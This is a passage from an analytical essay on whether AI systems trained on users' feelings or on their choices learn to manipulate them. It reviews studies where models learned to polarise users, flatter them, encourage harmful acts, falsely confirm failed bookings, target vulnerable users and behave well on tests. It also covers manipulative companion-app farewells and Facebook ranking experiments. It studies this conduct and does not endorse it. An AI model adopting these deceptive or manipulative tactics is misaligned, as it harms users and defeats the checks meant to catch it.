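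The counts are rough because a language model did the labelling. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 per cent on a set of mostly difficult ones. Even a perfect count might not predict influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods for detecting manipulation on conversations with real users and found that none correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed.

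The eight cues cover fear and guilt, which are unpleasant feelings, but not reassurance, flattery or leaving out bad news. The assistant that calms Ana by withholding the inspection report would therefore have a cue rate of zero.

### An emotional decision is still a choice

None of these experiments measured how easily an AI system can tamper with feelings as evidence. Sabour and colleagues compared choices about emotional subjects with choices about money. Someone with a quarrel to resolve, for example, rated four ways of dealing with it, and the researchers inferred a choice from the ratings. They did not measure whether the person felt better about the quarrel.

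The systems weren't learning anyone's values either. The manipulative chatbot's points existed only in its written instructions, and no user's reaction changed how it behaved with the next person. So the experiments can show what a system with a hidden goal can do, but not whether training on feelings or on choices is more likely to produce such a goal.

Shen and colleagues came close to a more relevant comparison. They had 1,035 people discuss an everyday problem with GPT-4o. The model's hidden incentives included making the user emotionally dependent on it and steering the user towards sponsored products. Harmful incentives moved people's beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction, while benign ones, such as encouraging users to seek support from people they knew, had no reliable effect. The researchers suggest that people already agreed with the benign messages, so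 their beliefs had less room to change. But the main analysis combines emotional dependence and commercial steering with three other incentives, and it measures beliefs instead of feelings or actions.

### An experiment that would compare the two signals

A direct comparison would keep the decision the same and vary the signal that the assistant learns from. For example, every participant could choose between two invented care homes, one of which has a bad inspection report and no compensating advantages. Steering would be easy to measure because no reasonable difference in taste could explain a preference for the worse home. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used this kind of choice with two index funds. Its chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost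 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the choice didn't weaken its influence.

In the care-home experiment, researchers would train three copies of the same assistant and have each recommend the worse home. They would reward the first when the user's messages about that home sounded relieved, the second when the user booked it, and the third, the control, only for accurate answers. All three could choose their words, decide which facts to mention, order the list and tick a box in advance. Giving them the same tools would keep differences in tools from confounding the comparison of reward signals. It would also let the researchers see whether the assistant rewarded for relief learned to withhold the report and whether the one rewarded for bookings learned to preselect the home.

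Equal effort would mean the same number of training conversations and the same maximum length for each. Much of the training would need simulated users, partly to avoid exposing thousands of people to a system that is still learning to mislead them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) have already trained language models on simulated feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. But simulation could bias this comparison. The adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues was less successful with real players than with simulated ones. If simulated users have realistic shopping habits but crude emotions, the assistant trained on relief will learn tricks that fail on real people, and feelings will look harder to influence than they are.

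After training, real people would each talk to one of the three assistants, chosen at random. They would then answer two questions in random order: which home they feel better about, and which they want to book. Because both questions offer the same two homes, the results can be compared without setting points on a mood scale against percentages. The effect on feelings would be the difference in the log-odds of feeling better about the worse home between people who talked to the assistant trained on relief and the control group. The effect on choices would be the difference in the log-odds of wanting to book the worse home between people who talked to the assistant trained on bookings and the control group. Software could also label the emotional tone of people's messages, since a deployed system would more often learn from tone than from a direct question.

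To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest difference, such as one between true pushes of 1.0 and 0.7, an experiment would need about 1,500 people in each of the three groups, or 4,500 in total. That is less than half the size of the Google DeepMind project, but almost twenty times the size of the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.

Asking everyone both questions would also show how far tampering with feelings changes choices, and vice versa. The assistant trained on relief might produce nearly as many bookings as the one trained on bookings. If so, a record of choices would offer little protection against tampering with feelings.

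Researchers could measure how wrong a value learner would be by estimating from half of the participants how much the assistant usually shifts answers, subtracting that amount from the other half's answers, and comparing the result with the control group. They should also repeat both questions a week later, once everyone has seen the inspection report. If people's relief disappears when they read the report, it was a response to missing information. If they still prefer the worse home after reading it, that would suggest that the assistant had changed what they wanted, or that they had grown attached to the home because they had booked it.

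To measure detection, researchers would need to ask every participant the same direct question, such as whether the assistant seemed to favour one home and why. The control group's answers would show how often people suspect an assistant that isn't manipulating them. Auditors could then judge a mix of conversations from all three groups, some with only the transcript and others with the inspection report and the booking page's settings as well.

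The hardest part would be making people care. An invented home for an invented parent may cause too little worry for reassurance to reduce, but a ticked box can still influence people who don't care. That would bias the experiment towards finding that choices are easier to influence than feelings. Researchers could repeat it with a real but harmless decision, such as which of two free evening classes to attend, and recruit people who are already nervous about starting one.

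## What models learn to do when trained on each signal

Researchers have trained separate systems on clicks, simulated moods and simulated ratings, and looked at the tactics that emerged. The proposed care-home experiment would instead use copies of one assistant. In most of the existing experiments, a program simulates the user, so the researchers had to decide in advance how that user would react.

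### Clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their idea of user tampering on a simulated news feed. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a reward for each click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, which affects how likely the user is to click on it. The "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10 per cent for either of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule is a crude version of a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

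The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. With left-leaning users, it spent about the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. After that it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and it used the same stages on users whose starting preferences weren't in its training. With the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't change, it instead showed what that user already liked.

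A rough calculation shows how giving up clicks early can increase the total. If the strong-left user's tastes never changed, 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. Suppose instead that showing her eight right-wing articles first was enough to raise her click rate to the limit. Those eight would get about one click in total, but the next 22 left-wing articles would get 16 or 17.

The recommender may have gained few extra clicks by polarising users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple rule that picks articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has done best. The simple rule got about as many clicks. This worries them because retraining kept producing the polarising strategy even though a safer one worked about as well. However, the simple rule's random articles include some from the opposing side, so it also polarises users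 a little by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would lose if it never polarised anyone.

Some of the researchers who studied changing reward functions had earlier tried to measure such changes before a recommender goes live. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues represent a user's tastes as a direction $u$ and an item as a direction $x$. The item's value to the user is $u^\top x$, which grows as the two directions align. Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that suit the content they expect to see. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

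The table shows the total value of the items that users chose over ten rounds, measured by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
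| Looks further ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked further ahead got the most engagement, but the items it recommended were worth nothing by users' original tastes. The one that looked only one step ahead moved users in the same direction, though less far. It had no incentive to plan for a change in their tastes, so a system can distort choices even when nothing in its training rewards planning to do so.

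To discourage these shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on the sum of all three measures:

$$u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + \tilde{u}_t^\top x_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the user's current tastes, $u_0$ the original ones and $\tilde{u}_t$ the ones that random recommendations would have produced. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, and the items became worth far more by the other two standards. The penalty is cautious by design, so it also discourages changes that users might welcome, such as discovering a new kind of music.

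A real developer can't observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 recorded sessions to infer tastes from choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly, which would have given a developer some warning, but they overrated the worst one. Judged by users' original tastes, the unpenalised far-sighted recommender's items had a true value of −0.08, but the model estimated 1.28. The method also needs a rule for how people choose given their tastes. The researchers tested it in a simulation they had deliberately built so that changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender.

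### Faces

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reviews several attempts to train machines on people's feelings, which began long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In Broekens's study, a robot learned faster when a person's facial expressions supplemented its ordinary reward, although the software needed nine stickers on the person's face to read them. Gordon and colleagues tested a tutoring robot with 34 preschool children for two months. Its reward combined how pleased and how engaged each child looked, and it learned to motivate different children in different ways. Leite and colleagues built a robot chess companion whose reward was the change in a child's mood after each empathic response. This reward directly trained the robot to change children's feelings, though it had only a small set of responses to choose from.

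Li and colleagues ran a much larger study at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained a program to play a version of the Mario video game. Visitors pressed keys to show approval or disapproval. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would count too, but only the key presses trained the program. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier for software to predict their key presses from their faces. In a later simulation, a program learned from these predictions alone.

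When someone smiles deliberately to train a system, the smile is closer to a rating than to an unguarded sign of feeling. Telling people that a system learns from their faces may therefore make their expressions easier to read but weaker evidence of what they feel.

### Simulated moods

A chatbot has many more ways to change how people feel. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, to comfort simulated users. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user from a script with a personality, a troubling event and a hidden wish about how the conversation should go. After every reply, it adjusted the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward. Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the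 simulator derives each change through written reasoning steps, but the simulator doesn't check the replies against any facts.

The average final score on test scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a very low score fell from 76 to 9 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 normally played the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what works on DeepSeek-V3 in particular. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions changed little, so a developer who ran only those tests would hardly have noticed the change in how the model treated people.

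Wang and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in each reply. At the start of training, advice lowered the simulated user's mood by about 4 points on average. As training went on, praise and expressions of empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. In the best version, the little advice the model gave improved the user's mood, which suggests that it had learned to time advice better. The researchers describe the change as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, though a simpler reading is that the model did more of whatever raised the score.

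The paper's category of "deep empathy" also includes stories from the supporter's own life, such as an example in the labelling instructions about crying under the quilt in the last year of high school. A language model can only make such stories up, and the paper doesn't count them separately from other kinds of empathy. The model's instructions also set the goal of improving its friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer, so the reward wasn't the only thing pushing it towards comfort.

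The reward doesn't measure whether the user's better mood is warranted. The simulator's scoring instructions cover what the reply expresses, whether it fits the user's purpose and hidden wish, and how the user would feel about it, but not whether it is true. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, users believe they did nothing wrong and want the other person to agree. The model can score well in these scenarios by agreeing, even if the user was partly to blame.

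Other scenarios reward something more demanding than comfort. The user wants help with self-reflection in 66 of them, a critical analysis of what went wrong in another 66, and advice that would really help in 58. But the reward favours criticism mainly when the user already wants it. Each conversation also lasts at most ten turns, so the user never finds out whether the advice worked.

The experiment couldn't show whether a model would learn to withhold bad news, as Ana's assistant does with the inspection report, because the model had no information that the simulated user lacked.

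The version that scored 79.2 wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The same training algorithm without this step reached 61.7. The paper says that models trained without the reasoning step drifted towards stock phrases such as "I'm here for you", but it also says that one of them was especially good at offering concrete, personal suggestions. It supports the second claim with scores from a language model acting as judge. It gives no figures for the first, which is therefore weak evidence that rewarding mood produces empty reassurance.

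What the models learned also depended on how easily the simulated user cheered up. The standard user's mood improved after 52 per cent of a set of test replies, and this user sometimes responded well to general encouragement that missed their hidden wish. The researchers also tried a more reserved user, whose mood improved after only 33 per cent. After training on the reserved user, the model with reasoning scored 66.4 on the standard test, while the model without reasoning scored 19.8, barely better than before training. If real people are similar, much of the reward that trains a system to comfort people will come from those who are easily comforted.

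### Ratings

Companies already train models on ratings from real users, as with Meta's use of heart reactions and OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Williams and colleagues studied where this can lead by training Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. They started from a version with ordinary safety training and tried four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users said they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave higher ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
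- In advice conversations, users weren't sure whether to try something harmful. Those who did it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of booking.
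- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These tactics appeared within a few rounds of training. Under the usual settings, each round collected 160 conversations per environment and trained the model on only the ten best-rated, treated as thumbs-up, and the ten worst-rated, treated as thumbs-down. Three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

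Some of the learned dishonesty carried over to situations the models hadn't trained on. A model that had learned to leave out risks in the advice conversations also lied consistently about bookings. Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't make them honest. The booking model typically invented a confirmation when it didn't write out its reasoning. When it did, it stopped inventing details but still didn't mention the error.

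Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming", because they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in users, such as changes in their values. A false booking confirmation doesn't change a user's values, but it makes a thumbs-up misleading evidence, because the user gives it believing that the trip has been booked.

It is unrealistic for every user in the therapy setting to reward bad advice, so the researchers also tested groups in which most users rated good advice higher. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to identify them from notes about their character and gave harmful advice almost only to them. It could do this without any description of users as gullible. When half the users rewarded bad advice and the only clue to which half was whether they liked red or blue, the model learned to target them by colour preference even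 faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model relied on users' later replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with the vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by having another language model discard harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking if they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often let this through, even though its instructions warned about hidden errors. The simulated error messages may have contributed to this tactic, because they included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. But that instruction was already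 there before the filter was added, so it can't explain why the tactic became more common.

Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. Scores on those tests often changed little even in models trained without the safety examples, and the differences disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. The test questions contained none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour, so the model could do well on them without recognising that it was being tested.

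Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A newer model might therefore pass even a test that contained the right clues.

### Feelings, options or concealment

Each system used the means that its designers had given it.

| Study | Reward | What the system learned | Means |
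|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Clicks | To polarise users, then serve their new tastes | Options |
| Carroll and colleagues | Engagement | To move users towards more profitable tastes | Options |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated mood | To praise and empathise more | Feelings |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy | Ratings | To encourage harmful wishes | Feelings |
| Williams and colleagues, advice | Ratings | To leave out risks | Concealment |
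| Williams and colleagues, booking | Ratings | To hide errors or discourage booking | Concealment, persuasion |

The recommenders could only choose items, and the chatbots could only choose words. This explains most of the pattern, so the table can't show that learning from choices leads systems to rearrange options or that learning from moods leads them to offer comfort. Systems concealed facts only when trained on ratings, but only those experiments gave them something to conceal, the failed booking. An assistant trained on moods might learn to hide inspection reports just as quickly if it had access to them.

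The amount of training is no better for ranking the signals. Williams and colleagues needed a few rounds of 160 conversations per environment. In the mood experiment, a language model judged that the best version's style had become more empathetic than solution-focused by step 150, or about 4,800 conversations if each step used one batch of 32. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built to steer choices between two squares needed hundreds of thousands of training steps.

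But that adversary started with no knowledge of people. A language model's original training text contains many examples of reassurance, flattery and excuses, so further training only has to make the model produce them more often. This probably makes it easier for chatbots to learn to tamper with feelings. It may also make it easier for them to learn to steer choices, since the same text contains a lot of sales talk.

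Simulated users limit all of these results. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their users, Wang and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3 decide what comforts someone, and Williams and colleagues made harmful advice pleasant to follow. These experiments show what models learn to do when people have a certain weakness, but not how common or strong that weakness is. The experiments on mood, defaults and dark patterns try to measure that.

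The result with 2 per cent of users matters partly because it relies less on realism. It requires only that a few people reward bad advice and that they have some trait the model can recognise. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people judged answers to factual and coding questions. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The study supports the results on concealment more than those on comfort, because the people were judging correctness and had no personal stake in the answers.

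One advantage of simulated users is that researchers can show them what the system left out. The penalty in the recommender study works by judging the same items against tastes that the recommender hadn't shaped. Researchers could run a similar check on moods and ratings by giving the simulated user everything the model knew and asking for the score again. A customer who learned that the booking had failed would presumably withdraw the thumbs-up. The check would help much less in the 66 scenarios where users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, because they already know what happened and the model only has to agree with their account.

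## Companion apps, social feeds and shopping sites in use

Evidence from people using real products is a useful check on the simulations, but companies rarely publish how a tactic got into a product. Outsiders can usually see how common the tactic is and sometimes how people respond to it, but not whether someone designed it or a system learned it.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell is an unusually clear sign of a person's choice, because she has just said what she wants to do next.

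The researchers then audited six of the most popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's character and said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked all 200 replies collected from each app for emotional pressure. They found it in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

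The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent. The paper also calls the 1,200 messages real farewells, although software sent them. The apps' replies were real, but the audit can't show how often paying customers get such replies after months with the same character.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the character, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13 per cent of the manipulative replies, the character acted as if the user couldn't leave without its permission, for instance by grabbing the user's arm.

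De Freitas and his co-authors tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4, then say goodbye. The companion answered at random with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

All five replies kept people longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who saw it sent another 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The paper describes this as up to 14 times more messages, which seems to count only the increase, since 3.60 is almost 16 times 0.23. Both ratios are so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a plain farewell. The effect size for messages was still 1.31, larger than for the aggressive dark patterns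 Luguri and Strahilevitz tested, though staying another minute is a much smaller commitment than a monthly subscription.

In these replies the companion produces a feeling to influence a choice. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how the reply had made them feel, and tested which feelings accounted for the extra messages. Curiosity explained the extra messages after the hint about one more thing. Anger helped explain them for all five replies, but it led people to write more without staying longer, as if they were telling the companion off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect, even though some of the replies seem designed to cause guilt. The researchers point out that guilt may not have time to matter in a single short chat.

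The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75 per cent of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they were polite about it. A system that learned what people value by counting their messages would have concluded that these people wanted to keep talking. Measuring feelings as well would have helped it interpret the angry replies, but might have made the error worse for replies to the hint, because curiosity looks like interest. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it didn't require much of a relationship.

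The risk of losing users also varied by tactic. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a plain farewell, 43 after the hint, 70 when the character begged the user to stay and 74 when it grabbed her arm. A company that watched both engagement and cancellations would have good reason to drop the begging and keep the hint.

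### Wording and voting on Facebook

Two Facebook experiments measured influence on feelings and on choices. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some users' feeds left out between 10 and 90 per cent of friends' posts that contained a positive word, while others left out posts that contained a negative word. Control groups had a similar number of posts removed at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in what people posted themselves.

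When the feed showed fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. When it showed fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. Both effects had a Cohen's *d* of 0.02. People's feelings may have changed more than their wording did, or they may only have matched the tone of the posts they saw. Either would change the evidence available to an AI system that learns people's values from their emotional wording.

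Removing emotional posts also changed how much people wrote, which is closer to a choice signal. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 per cent fewer words, and their use of positive words fell by a similar proportion. The experiment therefore changed both kinds of signal slightly, and neither clearly more than the other.

The study is better known for the ethical questions it raised than for its results, because Facebook treated agreement to its general terms of use as consent. Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, soon wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

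The experiment on choices took place on the day of the American congressional elections in November 2010. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million users saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

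The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without them had no measurable effect. The faces also raised the share of people clicking "I Voted" from 17.96 to 20.04 per cent, a 2.08-point increase that was about five times the increase in turnout. Clicking took no effort and let users show friends that they were good citizens, so a learning system that treated clicks as evidence of commitment to voting would have greatly overestimated the message's effect.

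The table puts these results on one scale. The voting-message figures use the same conversion as the dark-pattern figures, and the turnout figure assumes that roughly half of the matched users voted.

| Influence | Signal | Change in percentage points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts for a week | Positive words in own posts | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Fewer negative posts for a week | Negative words in own posts | −0.07 | 0.02 |
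| Friends' faces on a voting message | Clicks on "I Voted" | +2.08 | about 0.07 |
| Friends' faces on a voting message | Turnout | +0.39 | about 0.01 |

Neither feelings nor choices were clearly easier to change. The effects on clicks and votes differed more from each other than either did from the effect on emotional wording. The interventions were also unequal, since one experiment changed people's feeds for a week and the other added one message on one day.

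A second test gave fairly good support for the effect on turnout. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and matched about 15 million users to voting records. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, they estimated an increase in turnout of 0.24 percentage points. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.17 points, which could be due to chance.

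Both studies found that the message also affected close friends of the people who saw it. Bond and colleagues estimate that the 2010 message brought out 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 through friends. Jones and colleagues estimate 90,000 and 180,000 for 2012. This complicates the remedy of leaving a box unticked for a random half of users and comparing bookings. If people talk to each other, the ticked box also influences the comparison group, and the test underestimates its effect. In the 2010 experiment, nearly all the friends of people in the control group had seen the message.

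### How Facebook counted anger

In 2017 Facebook's ranking system began to count each emoji reaction, including "love", "sad" and "angry", as five likes. Facebook wanted people to post and talk more, and its engineers reasoned that a reaction showed a stronger impression than a like because it took an extra step. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents to reconstruct the problem this caused.

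That was probably true, but people don't always want more of what makes a strong impression on them. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a user that people could click "angry" to show that they disliked something, but the ranking system would then have shown them more of it.

Some employees suspected early on that the weights would favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Its researchers also found that politicians were exploiting the angry reaction. Managers cut the weight of all reactions from five likes to four in 2018, but rejected later proposals to treat anger differently from love. According to one employee, the company chose the cautious option because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions.

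In 2020 further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and in September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. The improvement may not be due to the change in anger's weight alone, because Facebook altered other signals around the same time. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people left to push posts up the feed.

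The unchanged activity suggests that Facebook had gained little from the extra points for anger. A harmful weight can stay in place for three years without being profitable if nobody tests removing it or managers don't want to decide which emotions count.

Reason (2021) objected that the story exaggerated the role of anger. "Love" had the same extra weight, and people used it about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million). They also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week. At five points per reaction, anger would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three buttons. But a feed ranks posts individually, and angry reactions, though rare overall, were concentrated on particular posts. A post with 1,000 of them scored as high as one with 5,000 likes.

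A company that learns from feelings therefore has to decide what each feeling means before any tampering begins. Once it has assigned weights to those feelings, other people can exploit them. In this case, publishers and politicians had a stronger incentive to provoke anger than the ranking system did, and a value learner would still learn from the anger they provoked.

### Changing the feed and asking people how they feel

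Researchers can now experiment on social feeds without the platform's permission, because a browser extension can reorder the feed on a volunteer's own computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer before the 2024 American presidential election. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published a later version in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down people's feeds for a week, and in a second it added more of them. Each experiment had a control group that saw its usual feed, and 1,256 people finished in total.

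People rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when the feed showed fewer hostile posts, and they rose by 5.1 and 4.4 when it showed more. The extension added only about 11 posts a day on average. Calm and excitement didn't change. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. Moods induced in the laboratory seem to fade in much the same way.

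There was no significant change in how often the same people visited, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reposted what they saw. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison from a platform in use, and it favours the view that feelings are easier to shift than choices. However, it is weak evidence that choices stayed the same. The group that saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 per cent in the control group, and the experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was chance. The extension also wasn't trying to change what people clicked on. A platform that learned only from likes and visits would still have had little evidence that its users were getting angrier.

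Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, over six months from September 2024 to February 2025. They reordered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X using five new ranking systems, which favoured constructive posts, posts that supporters of both parties would like, or reliable news. The 9,386 participants included a control group. Taken together, the systems slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on well-being.

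Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Across the three platforms, people also reported slightly worse experiences of social media. On X, training a system on time spent would therefore have favored the new feeds, while training it on survey answers would probably have favored the old ones. Neither signal would have captured the drop in hostility that the designers wanted.

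Stray and colleagues think the worse experiences may have come from unpleasant news, or from losing valued posts by accounts people followed. The ranking systems that added news and challenged political stereotypes had the worst ratings. But adding news was also one of the two methods that most clearly reduced hostility, so bad feelings aren't always evidence of a bad result. An inspection report might similarly make Ana feel worse but help her choose better.

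Both experiments covered only desktop computers, and their participants had agreed to install the extension. Stray and colleagues collected 16,823 responses to the opening survey but only 3,739 to the last one, although the people who dropped out didn't differ noticeably from those who stayed.

### Dark patterns on shopping sites

Evidence about shopping sites mostly shows how common manipulative designs are. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used an automated browser to go through the steps of buying something on about 11,000 shopping sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11 per cent of the sites. They looked mainly at text, so they would have missed tricks that relied on colour or layout.

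Official inspections have found much higher rates. In early 2024, consumer authorities in the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. About 76 per cent used at least one possible dark pattern, and 67 per cent used more than one. This doesn't show that dark patterns became seven times as common in five years, because subscription sellers have more to gain from making it hard to cancel and the inspectors looked for different things.

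Neither figure is comparable with the 37 per cent for companion apps, because both count sites with at least one dark pattern anywhere, while the 37 per cent counts single replies to a goodbye. Since users say goodbye many times, someone using one of the apps that apply emotional pressure more often would almost certainly encounter it within a few days.

How common a tactic is is also weak evidence of how well it works. Low-stock messages were the most common type in the crawl, and countdown timers were common too. Yet in the experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, urging people to act quickly didn't raise sign-ups. Shops may copy these features from each other because they are easy to add, or the features may work better for ordinary products than for the data-protection plan used in the experiment.

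### Designed or learned

People designed most of the influence on shopping sites. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that sold dark patterns as ready-made features, so a shop could add a countdown timer even if no system had learned that timers work. At Facebook, engineers chose the ranking weights, while software predicted which posts would get reactions and publishers adapted to what ranked well.

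Nobody outside the companies knows why companion apps produce clingy goodbyes. The language model may have picked them up from its training text, such as romance stories. A company may have told the model to keep users talking. On some apps, users create many of the characters and may have made some of them possessive on purpose. Or a company may have trained its model on how long people stay, and the model may have learned what keeps them there. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but not that it did so in these apps. De Freitas and his co-authors leave the question open.

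The clean record of Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, but not why the others don't, because Flourish differs from them in its purpose, its income and probably its instructions to the model. To isolate the effect of training, an auditor would have to say goodbye to two versions of the same model, from before and after a company trained it on engagement, with the same characters and instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a rare case in which a company compared versions of its own model and published an explanation.

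Ordinary product testing blurs the distinction further. Suppose a designer writes ten farewells and software keeps the one that gets the most replies. A person wrote every word, but no one decided that the app should play on users' curiosity. The same process can select a default, a button label or the order of a list, so it can lead to tampering with choices as easily as with feelings.

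## Which kind of tampering people and auditors detect

A value learner can correct for tampering only if someone notices it. The user, an outside auditor and the developer each see different evidence, so one of them may easily spot a tactic that another misses.

### Looking for tricks on a screen

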